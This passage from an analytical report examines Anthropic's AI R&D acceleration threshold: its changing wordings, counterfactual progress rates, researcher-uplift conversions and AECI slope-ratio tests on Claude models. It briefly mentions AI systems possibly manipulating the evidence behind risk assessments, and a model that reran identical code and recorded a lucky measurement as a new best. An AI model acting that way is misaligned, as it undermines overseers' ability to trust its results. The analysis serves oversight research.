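The changelog's second description is closer to the truth. The February reference rate was the rate of progress in a fixed set of years, while the April one is an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI's help, which can change every year. If we use Epoch AI's pre-April 2024 rate of 8.3 points per year for 2018–2024, the February threshold is about 17 points per year, whatever happens later. The April threshold is 14 if progress without AI would now run at 7 points per year, and 30 if it would run at 15. But AI contributed little to AI research between 2018 and 2024, so Anthropic may have always meant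 those years as a stand-in for progress without AI's help.

The July change addresses the case where AI progress is steady or slowing, but Anthropic estimates that it is dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. Under the April wording, this counted as double the rate. Anthropic decided that it should not cross the threshold, because there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. This would be the case if a slowdown from other causes kept offsetting AI's growing contribution. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

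This answer fits the purpose of an acceleration threshold, which is to detect progress that is too fast for scheduled safety work. If models improve at the usual speed, each Risk Report covers the usual amount of new capability, no matter how much of the research AI does.

### Three cases in index points

The next table applies the April and July rate tests to three invented cases. All figures are points per year on a capability index.

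| Case | Actual rate | Counterfactual rate | Fastest past rate | April threshold | July threshold | Rate test met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 14 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 28 | April only |
| Near miss | 30 | 15 | 16 | 30 | 32 | April only |
| Clear acceleration | 34 | 15 | 16 | 30 | 32 | Both |

In the first case, AI has doubled the speed of progress, but progress without it would have halved, so the index rises exactly as fast as it did in its best years. Anthropic had this situation in mind in July, and the rate is half the new threshold.

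In the near miss, progress is almost twice as fast as ever before, and AI accounts for half of it. Progress falls short of the July test by 2 points per year, a gap far too small for anyone to measure. The uncertainty about twice Epoch's rate before April 2024, for example, spans 10 points. An evaluator therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

If *C* is the counterfactual rate and *P* is the fastest past rate, the April threshold is 2*C* and the July threshold is twice the larger of *C* and *P*. The two differ only when progress without AI would have been slower than in its best years. AI then has to multiply the counterfactual rate by 2*P*/*C* to meet the July threshold. This factor is 2.1 in the near miss, 4 in the case of steady progress, and 3 if progress without AI would have been a third slower than *P*.

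In addition to the rate test, the threshold requires that AI be a plausible cause and that the trend point toward further acceleration. Steady progress might have passed the April version of the trend condition, since almost any trend *could* lead to acceleration. It would probably fail the July version, which makes the past rate partly redundant in that case, though a number is still easier to check than a forecast.

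### What a past rate has in its favor

The best argument for using a past rate is that people can observe it. Companies release models on known dates, and outsiders can score them on an index. Two evaluators who agree on the index, the models and the years will get the same rate, and neither has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI help.

Even so, agreeing on those choices is hard. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's comparison, which used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the reference period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might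 have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

Anthropic's rule also requires choosing a period length, because it uses the *fastest* extended period. The shorter the period, the more a lucky run of releases can raise the maximum. On Epoch's index, the fastest single year from 2022 to 2024 was 2024, with a gain of 16.5 points. The fastest two-year period averaged 11.9 points a year, and all three years averaged 11.1. Doubling these rates gives thresholds of about 33, 24 and 22 points a year.

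Requiring at least three model generations guards against this, but only if people agree on what a generation is. Three generations take about 14 months if each lasts 20 weeks, as in OpenAI's example, but about two years if each lasts nearly eight months, the gap between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus.

The threshold also depends on the date chosen for the start of significant AI help. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when coding agents arrived. The end of 2024 is therefore a reasonable cutoff. Including 2025 would raise the fastest two-year average from 11.9 points to 14.1 and the threshold from 24 to 28.

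The more serious weakness is that comparing with a past rate doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes of progress. Suppose the fastest past rate is 16, and a company then hires heavily and builds many more data centers, so that progress without AI would run at 20. AI's help brings the actual rate to 34, which is more than twice the past rate but only 1.7 times the rate without AI. A rule based only on the past rate would count this as a doubling, although AI contributed just 14 of the 34 points. In 2024, progress on Epoch's index sped up 1.85-fold, nearly a doubling, before AI could have contributed much.

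### Estimating what never happened

A counterfactual rate deals with this problem directly, since extra staff and chips raise both the counterfactual rate and the actual one. But nobody can observe the counterfactual rate, and every way of estimating it has drawbacks.

The simplest way to estimate the counterfactual rate is to extend the last trend from before AI made a significant contribution. This assumes that nothing else has changed since then, which is the point in doubt. It also makes the counterfactual rate equal to a past rate, so the second comparison in Anthropic's July wording would add little.

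Another way is to start from researcher uplift, meaning how many times more work researchers do with AI's help, and convert it into a rate of progress. The conversion is uncertain because progress also depends on compute.

METR instead guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the observed acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, although factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

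METR's two estimates together give a rough counterfactual rate. If the past rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, or 0.72, progress without AI would run at 1.18. Actual progress would then be nearly twice the past rate but only about 1.6 times the rate without AI, well short of double.

More generally, if AI causes a share *s* of the acceleration, progress reaches double the counterfactual rate only when it runs at 2*s* / (2*s* − 1) times the past rate:

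| AI's share of the acceleration | Speed needed, as a multiple of the past rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 80% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 6 |
| 50% or less | Never reached |

The last row is surprising, but it follows from the definition. If other causes supply at least half of every additional point, the counterfactual rate rises by at least half a point for each point added to the actual rate, so the actual rate never reaches double the counterfactual rate. Applied strictly, the rate test therefore already requires AI to be the main cause. Anthropic's separate condition about causes sounds much more lenient, since it requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

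The figure of 1.6 is too rough to rely on much. The 80% is a guess, and METR's reference period runs to October 2025, so it includes some months in which coding agents were already helping. Without them, progress would have been slower and the ratio higher.

The estimate also gets worse with time. Suppose progress without AI ran at 14 points per year at the end of 2024, and might since have slowed or sped up by 20% each year. Double the counterfactual rate would then be between 22 and 34 points per year after one year, 18 and 40 after two, and 14 and 48 after three. So after three years, progress at the original 14 points per year might count as a doubling, or even triple that rate, 42 points per year, might not.

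The speedup also depends on which world without AI is used for comparison. If Anthropic lost its AI tools tomorrow, teams that had organized their work around them would probably do worse than teams that had never had them. Suppose actual progress is 14 points per year, a company that never used AI would manage 10, and one that suddenly lost it would manage 6. The speedup is 1.4 compared with the first company and 2.3 compared with the second. Anthropic's phrase "absence of significant AI contributions" fits the first comparison better, but an employee asked how much slower work would be without Claude may well be thinking of the second.

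Anthropic's August 2026 estimate shows how much can depend on judgment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version of the same Risk Report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

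If a threshold is set at exactly 2, the difference between 1.97 and 2 decides whether it is met, but no method of estimating a counterfactual rate is anywhere near that precise.

### What each wording gets wrong

Any long period of steady progress in which researchers came to depend on AI would have triggered the April wording needlessly. The wording would even have covered very slow progress. If the index rose by 4 points per year and would have risen by 2 without AI, progress would be at double the counterfactual rate, although less than a third as fast as in the case of steady progress above. Models would be improving slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but Anthropic would still have had to treat them as highly capable, the category that can require outside review of its Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, a delay in development.

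Comparing with a world without AI help could also have left the threshold permanently met. Once AI does much of the research in a field, progress there will probably always be more than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Meeting the threshold would then show only that researchers use AI, much as engineers use computers.

The July wording has the opposite problem, because a slowdown from other causes can hide AI's contribution. Suppose progress without AI starts at 14 points per year and halves every two years, while the factor by which AI multiplies progress starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The actual rate stays at 14 points per year. After four years, progress is four times as fast as it would be without AI, but the speed test still shows nothing unusual.

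That is harmless as long as the slowdown lasts. But if a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ended, progress without AI might return to 14 points per year. With AI quadrupling that rate, actual progress would jump to 56 points per year, double the July threshold, with little warning. Anthropic could act earlier if it expected the jump, because its rule covers expected as well as observed progress, but it might not expect it. A model this useful might also meet the test of replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

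Some of the dangers Anthropic associates with this threshold don't depend on the speed of progress. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. This would be just as worrying if progress held steady at 14 points per year. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers part of this danger, but the recommendations for that threshold are less demanding.

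On balance, the July wording is better for detecting acceleration. The April comparison would still be useful as an earlier warning that draws attention without triggering the full set of measures. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

### Crossing the threshold on expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold as worded in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing this conclusion on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The conclusion therefore depended on the words "observe or expect", which Anthropic introduced in April.

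This makes the determination easier to reconcile with METR's figures. A current rate of 1.9 times the past rate, and perhaps 1.6 times the counterfactual one, falls short of both tests, but a company that expects further acceleration can still conclude that it will pass them. It also makes the determination harder for outsiders to check, because the future and counterfactual rates are estimates and much of the evidence is private.

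METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The day before the filing, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold but called that assessment uncertain. The statements in the system card and the filing can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

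They do expose a gap in the policy. The February wording was about what a *model* could do, but since April the speed test has been about the rate of progress of a company or an industry. The requirement for outside review, however, still applies to Risk Reports that cover a *model* past the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, that requirement may not apply yet.

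## Estimating progress from how much faster researchers work

Anthropic's threshold covers doublings the company expects as well as those it observes. An expected doubling has to come from a forecast, because a new model's effect on research shows up only in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview makes this point about the company's capability index, where a model's score reflects the help its developers got from earlier models.

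Soon after a developer starts using a model, it can estimate researcher uplift, or how many times more work researchers do with AI's help. The proposed rules for converting uplift into a rate of progress differ greatly. By one estimate, the rate of progress doubles when uplift reaches about 5, and by another, when it reaches about 40.

### Why doubling researchers' output does not double progress

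Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a team has enough chips for ten large experiments a week and AI helps it design forty, it can still run only ten. The extra designs help because the team can pick the most promising ten, but its research does not go four times as fast.

Part of past progress came from larger training runs, which faster research does not speed up directly. By Anthropic's growth factors for 2018–2024, 40% of progress on a logarithmic scale came from more training compute and 60% from better methods. If methods improved twice as fast and compute grew as before, overall progress would be only 1.6 times as fast.

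Anthropic adds a third reason, which is that further improvements get harder to find. It expects doubling the rate of progress to take "far more than a doubling" of headcount or productivity.

### The Mythos Preview poll

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than they would be without AI. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. The Decoder reports that 130 employees took part in the survey, which it dates to March 2026, and that the median was also 4x. It also reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower.

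The poll, run on Slack, was informal and opt-in, and asked about uplift on "core team projects", according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which draws on Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Respondents chose from fixed options, and the question gave 1.25 times uplift as an example, which might have influenced their answers. Anthropic cautioned that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to produce reliable figures. Todd suspects that the heaviest AI users were the most likely to answer.

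In May, METR (2026) criticized the earlier Anthropic survey behind the company's February Risk Report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Such self-reports can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls an experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

Any conversion also depends on what "4 times" means, which is unclear. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt prefers a definition in which an uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would get as much value from its current AI tools as from having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Quadrupling the staff would be much less valuable.

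Employees may instead have estimated how much longer their current work would take without AI. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* argues that such estimates overstate the speedup, because people have shifted toward tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a researcher used to spend four days a week on experiments and one day making charts, and AI now lets her make ten times as many charts in that day. Her week's work would take 14 days without AI, or 2.8 times as long. But she didn't think most of those charts were worth making before, so her research has probably sped up by much less than 2.8 times.

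In a separate METR (2026) survey, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median change in the value of that work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

### Two conversions of the same number

Anthropic called the figure of 4 consistent with its own experience of the model. But it combined the figure with its estimates of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast as without AI. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through productivity alone would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40.

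Greenblatt accepts that a 4x uplift would not double the speed of progress, but he thinks it would come much closer. He estimates that it would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 5.3x. He doubts that the true uplift was anywhere near 4x, and guesses, with low confidence, that it was 1.55x.

A simple formula makes the two positions easier to compare:

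progress = uplift^*a*

Here "progress" is the rate of progress as a multiple of the rate without AI, and the exponent *a* measures how much of the uplift carries over to progress. If *a* were 1, doubling researchers' output would double progress, and if it were 0, uplift would have no effect. The formula is a simplification, because the true exponent may change as uplift grows.

| Estimate | Uplift that doubles progress | Implied *a* | Progress at 4 times uplift |
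|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands its model | about 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Greenblatt | about 5.6 | 0.40 | 1.75 |

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group. Greenblatt's own figure is 5.3, slightly below the 5.6 given for him, because he uses a more detailed formula. Todd converts a 1.6 times uplift into about 1.2 times progress, which implies an exponent of 0.39, almost the same as Greenblatt's.

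Anthropic's statement that progress was less than twice as fast is true in every row of the table, so it does little to settle the dispute. The claim about 40 matters much more, because it suggests that Anthropic was far from the threshold in April. By Greenblatt's figures, however, uplift had to rise by only another third to reach it, if the poll was right.

### Where Greenblatt's exponent comes from

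Greenblatt first estimates the speed of research on better methods:

research speed = uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

"Compute" is the computing power available for experiments, relative to before. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both researchers' speed and their compute doubles the speed of research. If compute stays the same, a 4-times uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast.

He then assumes that better methods supply two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs supply the remaining third. Only the methods part speeds up, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. The overall pace doubles when research on methods goes 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 5.3.

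Greenblatt presents these numbers as judgments rather than measurements, and also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The share of progress that comes from methods is also open to dispute. The next table shows the uplift needed to double progress for three values of the labor exponent and three values of this share.

| Share of progress from better methods | Labor exponent 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
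|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds (Greenblatt) | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 60% (Anthropic's 2018–2024 estimate) | 4.1 | 6.0 | 27 |
| Half (Anthropic's round-number example) | 4.8 | 7.4 | 39 |

The labor exponent matters far more than the share. With an exponent of 0.7, the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's poll would already have roughly doubled progress. Anthropic's claim is possible within this kind of model, but only with the most pessimistic value of both inputs, which gives the last entry, 39, almost matching Anthropic's 40.

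Anthropic may also have allowed for diminishing returns, which Greenblatt leaves out because he is estimating the immediate change in speed. If so, part of the disagreement is about how long the speedup has to last. Their approaches cannot be compared more closely because Anthropic's system card does not give its estimates of the exponent. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its model or have outsiders review it. In July, Kwa noted that the method was still not public.

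### If compute is a hard limit

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that faster researchers can always partly make up for scarce compute. The more general constant elasticity of substitution function adds a parameter for how easily one input can replace the other. This parameter is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and lower if each input is of little use without the other.

Lowering the elasticity to 0.5 while keeping Greenblatt's other numbers would limit research on methods to 2.2 times its normal speed without more compute, however productive the researchers became. Overall progress could then never exceed 1.8 times its normal rate, so no amount of uplift would double it. At an elasticity of 0.8, an uplift of 6.4 would be enough to double it.

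Greenblatt thinks the Cobb-Douglas form is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than about 30-fold. An uplift of 40 is outside that range, so his formula cannot show that Anthropic is wrong. But its answer is very different from Anthropic's, with progress more than five times as fast at that uplift. Even if that is much too high, it is hard to see how progress could be only twice as fast unless compute is close to a hard limit.

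Compute for experiments is also growing, by about threefold per year according to Kwa. Under Greenblatt's formula, that growth makes research 1.6 times as fast each year even with no help from AI. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then be 5.1 times as fast as at the start, before any diminishing returns, but AI's help would account for only a factor of 2.

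An estimate based on uplift compares progress with the counterfactual rate, which includes the same extra compute but not the uplift. It cannot show whether progress has also doubled relative to its fastest past rate, which Anthropic's July wording requires. For that, an evaluator needs to forecast compute growth and how quickly good ideas are getting harder to find.

### Later figures from Anthropic

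Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures lines of code and not their quality.

Kwa, whose METR colleagues do not all agree with him, converted the factor of 8 into an estimate of researcher uplift. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI did not speed up the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas model, this gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are complements or substitutes, because the amount of code people choose to write already reflects how useful more code is to them. But it does depend on the share of time spent coding, and would be 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%.

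AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. Kwa calculated that if AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from METR's experiment with developers, uplift falls to around 2. His central estimate was about 2.5, and he noted that help with tasks other than coding could raise it.

Kwa estimated that an uplift of 3.5 times would double the speed of research and development. That estimate leaves out the third of progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so an uplift of 5.3 times is the better comparison.

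The next table converts the main uplift figures into rates of progress, using the exponents implied by Anthropic and Greenblatt.

| Researcher uplift | Progress if *a* is 0.19 | Progress if *a* is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate, second quarter of 2026) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll, March 2026) | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 8 (growth in code output, taken at face value) | 1.5 | 2.3 |

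With the lower exponent, even the inflated uplift figure of 8 would leave progress well short of doubling, so measuring uplift better would hardly matter. Whether progress has doubled under the higher exponent depends on where Anthropic's uplift falls between 4 and 8, which the poll is far too crude to show.

Uplift was also rising fast. According to Todd, the median uplift in Anthropic's February survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was 2, half the figure for Mythos Preview. The surveys share many biases, so the increase may be more reliable than either number. But some of the increase could come from people moving to tasks that suit the newer model.

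In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the acceleration from AI as meaningful but "short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall progress. Most of the acceleration was in engineering, not in research judgment. Anthropic bases this assessment on internal measures that combine productivity estimates with usage and output data. It publishes few of these measures, for competitive reasons.

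By August, as SiliconANGLE reported, Anthropic was less confident that it was below the threshold, and its private central estimate was just under 2. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the conversion Anthropic used in April. With an exponent of 0.19, METR's figure of 1.97 times the rate without AI would require an uplift of about 37, nine times the March figure. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.40, it would require an uplift of only 5.4, which is a plausible increase in five months. Unless the August estimate was based on something other than researchers' productivity, Anthropic had probably moved much closer to Greenblatt's view of how much uplift speeds up progress.

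## Testing whether the trend has bent: Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Besides forecasting from researcher uplift, Anthropic tests whether its models have already started to improve faster. In April 2026 it fitted straight lines to their scores on the AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's index, and found that the trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Later models have improved at roughly the old pace, so the steepening was probably a one-time jump.

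### How the slope-ratio test works

Anthropic first puts models on one scale, using the same kind of curve as Epoch. The April fit included about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic counted a model tested both with and without written reasoning as two models. Only a few models and benchmarks linked the internal and public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with Epoch's.

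To measure the trend, Anthropic keeps only its own models, takes the best-scoring version of each, and drops any model that didn't beat all the earlier ones. Then it chooses a breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

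Epoch estimated the breakpoint from the data when it analyzed the 2024 speedup. Anthropic instead tried three breakpoints, at the dates of the three models before Mythos Preview. The table shows the lowest and highest results.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope (points per year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

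The slopes before each breakpoint are almost the same, so nearly all the difference between the results comes from how fast scores rose afterward. One breakpoint gives a multiple just below the required 2, and the other gives more than double that.

### How much depends on one model

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, only one later model remains, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published its scores just 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6. If the two lines meet at the breakpoint, as in Ho and colleagues' method, the later line has to pass exactly through Mythos Preview. The slope ratio is then

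ratio = 1 + *d* / (*s* × *t*)

where *d* is how far the new model lies above the old line, *s* is the old slope, and *t* is the time since the breakpoint in years. A ratio of 4.3 implies that Mythos Preview was about 8.6 points above the old line.

Because *t* is so small, the publication date has a large effect. The next table keeps Mythos Preview's score fixed and changes the date.

| Publication date | Later slope (points per year) | Slope ratio |
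|---|---|---|
| March 7 | 137 | 8.7 |
| April 7 (actual) | 67 | 4.3 |
| May 7 | 45 | 2.9 |
| July 7 | 27 | 1.7 |

If Anthropic had published the same model three months later, the highest of its three ratios would have been below 2. The choice of date is also somewhat arbitrary, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24 and Anthropic never made the model generally available.

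The ratio is also sensitive to errors in Mythos Preview's score. Each additional point adds 6 points per year to the later slope and almost 0.4 to the ratio. Anthropic later estimated the score at 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. An error of that size would put the ratio anywhere from 3.3 to 5.8, even if every other score were exact.

The lower ratio, 1.86, is less sensitive to Mythos Preview because two models come after that breakpoint. But it is so close to 2 that lowering the earlier slope by 7%, from 15.5 to 14.4 points per year, would raise the ratio to 2.

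Anthropic's estimate of the earlier slope changed by more than that nine days after the Mythos Preview card. The Claude Opus 4.7 system card put the trend through Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points per year, based on eight models. Dividing 28.8 by 13.6 gives a ratio of 2.1, although the new fit probably changed the later slope as well. The Opus 4.7 card also placed Mythos Preview only 5.8 points above the old line. With these figures, the formula gives a ratio of 3.6 for the Opus 4.6 breakpoint instead of 4.3.

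Mythos Preview scored about five months of progress above the old trend's prediction (5.8 / 13.6). The test can't show whether the rate of progress had doubled, because a single high score could come from a one-time jump just as easily as from a steeper trend.

### Robustness checks and the shortage of hard benchmarks

Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the ratio was relatively stable. But in the same card's conclusion, Anthropic says the size of the bend varies "significantly" with changes to the data and method. Anthropic did not publish the ratios from these checks, so readers can't tell whether any fell below 1.86.

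Anthropic also refitted the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available at the time. This is a good check because new models might routinely look exceptional at release and ordinary once more data arrive. If that had happened with earlier Claude models, the jump at Mythos Preview would be much weaker evidence that the trend has bent. Anthropic described the check but did not report its result.

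Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. It used the ones it already tracks, which avoids picking benchmarks to suit a conclusion but still favors whatever the company finds worth measuring. A different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. On the index's curve, going from 95% to 98% counts as much as going from 50% to 72%, so a few wrongly graded answers can noticeably change the estimate for a model that gets nearly everything right. Harder benchmarks would help, but there were few at Mythos Preview's level.

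The published error bars are probably too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with new sets of benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives an interval about half as wide as the standard one. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but the same problem probably applies.

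### Why Anthropic found no crossing in April

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its rate of progress and also relied on its employees' experience of using the model, but outsiders can check only some of this evidence.

| Anthropic's reason | What an outsider can check |
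|---|---|
| Human researchers made the advances behind the jump, without much help from AI | Almost nothing, because the details are confidential |
| The slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed | The reasoning, and the scores of later models |
| A 4-times uplift does not double progress | The survey result, but not the conversion |
| Early reports of major discoveries by the model shrank on closer inspection | Only Anthropic's summary |
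| The model is not close to replacing researchers | A small survey and a few examples that Anthropic chose |

Anthropic's crediting of the bend to human researchers is the most direct evidence about its cause, but the company acknowledges that it is also the hardest to substantiate publicly. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who were describing their own work. It gave outside reviewers some additional detail, but everyone else has to take the claim on trust. Without that claim, the bend could count toward the threshold.

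The point about timing is correct, but it only counts against Mythos Preview as the cause of a doubling. Anthropic could still have met the threshold, because under the April wording, which took effect five days before the card, a doubling caused by Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would also have counted.

Anthropic's follow-up of early success stories is informative even though nobody can verify it. In the first weeks of internal use, employees reported several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic found that the contributions were real but smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only positive reports, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

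Anthropic gave the most weight to its employees' daily experience. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also published examples of the model's mistakes. During one optimization task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

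This evidence mostly concerns the other way to meet the threshold, replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. A model could fall far short of that and still double the rate of progress by being extremely good at a few important tasks. Anthropic considered this unlikely and expected to notice such a model. That expectation seems reasonable for an extreme case, but a gradual doubling spread over many small tasks would be much harder to notice.

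Anthropic held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. This caution was appropriate, because the slope had bent and the main reason for not attributing the bend to AI was confidential.

### A jump or a steeper line

Later models are the best test of whether the slope doubled or there was a one-time jump. The gap between new models and the old trend line should have grown by about 1.1 points per month if the slope had doubled, and stayed the same after a one-time jump.

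Opus 4.7, the next model, scored 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, within the error. This is only weak evidence against an acceleration, because Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored below Mythos Preview, on a reduced set of 11 benchmarks, and Anthropic kept its earlier conclusion.

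Neither model changed the slope ratio, because the test only includes models that set a record. This rule makes sense for measuring the best available capability, but it means a run of models that fall short of the record can't bring the ratio back down.

Claude Mythos 5 was the next to set one. Anthropic found that it was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been, and took this as evidence against gains that compound from one model to the next. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic described it as the first Opus model above the trend. It saw no further change in slope but said this was "not conclusive". Claude Mythos 5.1 was above the line by a similar margin, and Anthropic now interpreted the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time upward shift in the whole trend.

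Anthropic refits the index for each system card, so scores from different cards may not be directly comparable. The table lists the scores each card reports.

| System card | Scores reported |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7: 154.1; Opus 4.8: 155.5; Mythos Preview: 158.3 |
| Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview: 158.9; Mythos 5: 161.3 |
| Opus 5 | Mythos 5: 161.3; Opus 5: 162.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5: 159.5; Opus 5: 160.7; Mythos 5.1: 162.0 |

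Mythos 5's score is 1.8 points lower in the Mythos 5.1 card than in its own, although the model hadn't changed. On a common scale, Mythos 5.1 is 1.3 points better than Opus 5, but it looks slightly worse when compared with the score in Opus 5's own card.

Comparing models only within the same card avoids this problem. Mythos 5 was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5, a total gain of 4.9 points. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 card after its August Risk Report and by September 22, roughly 4 to 5.5 months after Mythos Preview. The next table compares that gain with the jump before it, measured from the old line's value on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

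| Period | Gain (points) | Points per year | Multiple of the old slope (13.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 8.1 | 48 | 3.6 |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 | 4.9 | 11 to 15 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 | 13.0 | 21 to 27 | 1.5 to 2.0 |

After Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best published scores rose at about the old rate. If the slope had doubled, Mythos 5.1 should have scored about 9 to 12 points above Mythos Preview instead of 4.9. This supports Anthropic's interpretation of a single jump but doesn't quite prove it, because the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158 to 169, and the upper end is compatible with a doubled slope.

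The last row may help explain why METR later found a large acceleration in the same index. METR's ratio of 1.9 covers the period since October 2025, which includes the jump at Mythos Preview, so progress need not have been twice as fast by the end. METR used a different method and included data from after Mythos 5.1, so the table can't show how much of the 1.9 comes from the jump.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, discusses an unreleased internal model that the August report calls Model 2. Anthropic considered it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but did not see a leap like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Its lead on the AECI was only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that this figure is too low, because Anthropic may not have given an internal research model the broad skills that the index rewards. If he is right, a model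 could speed up AI research considerably without standing out on the index.

### Other explanations for the jump

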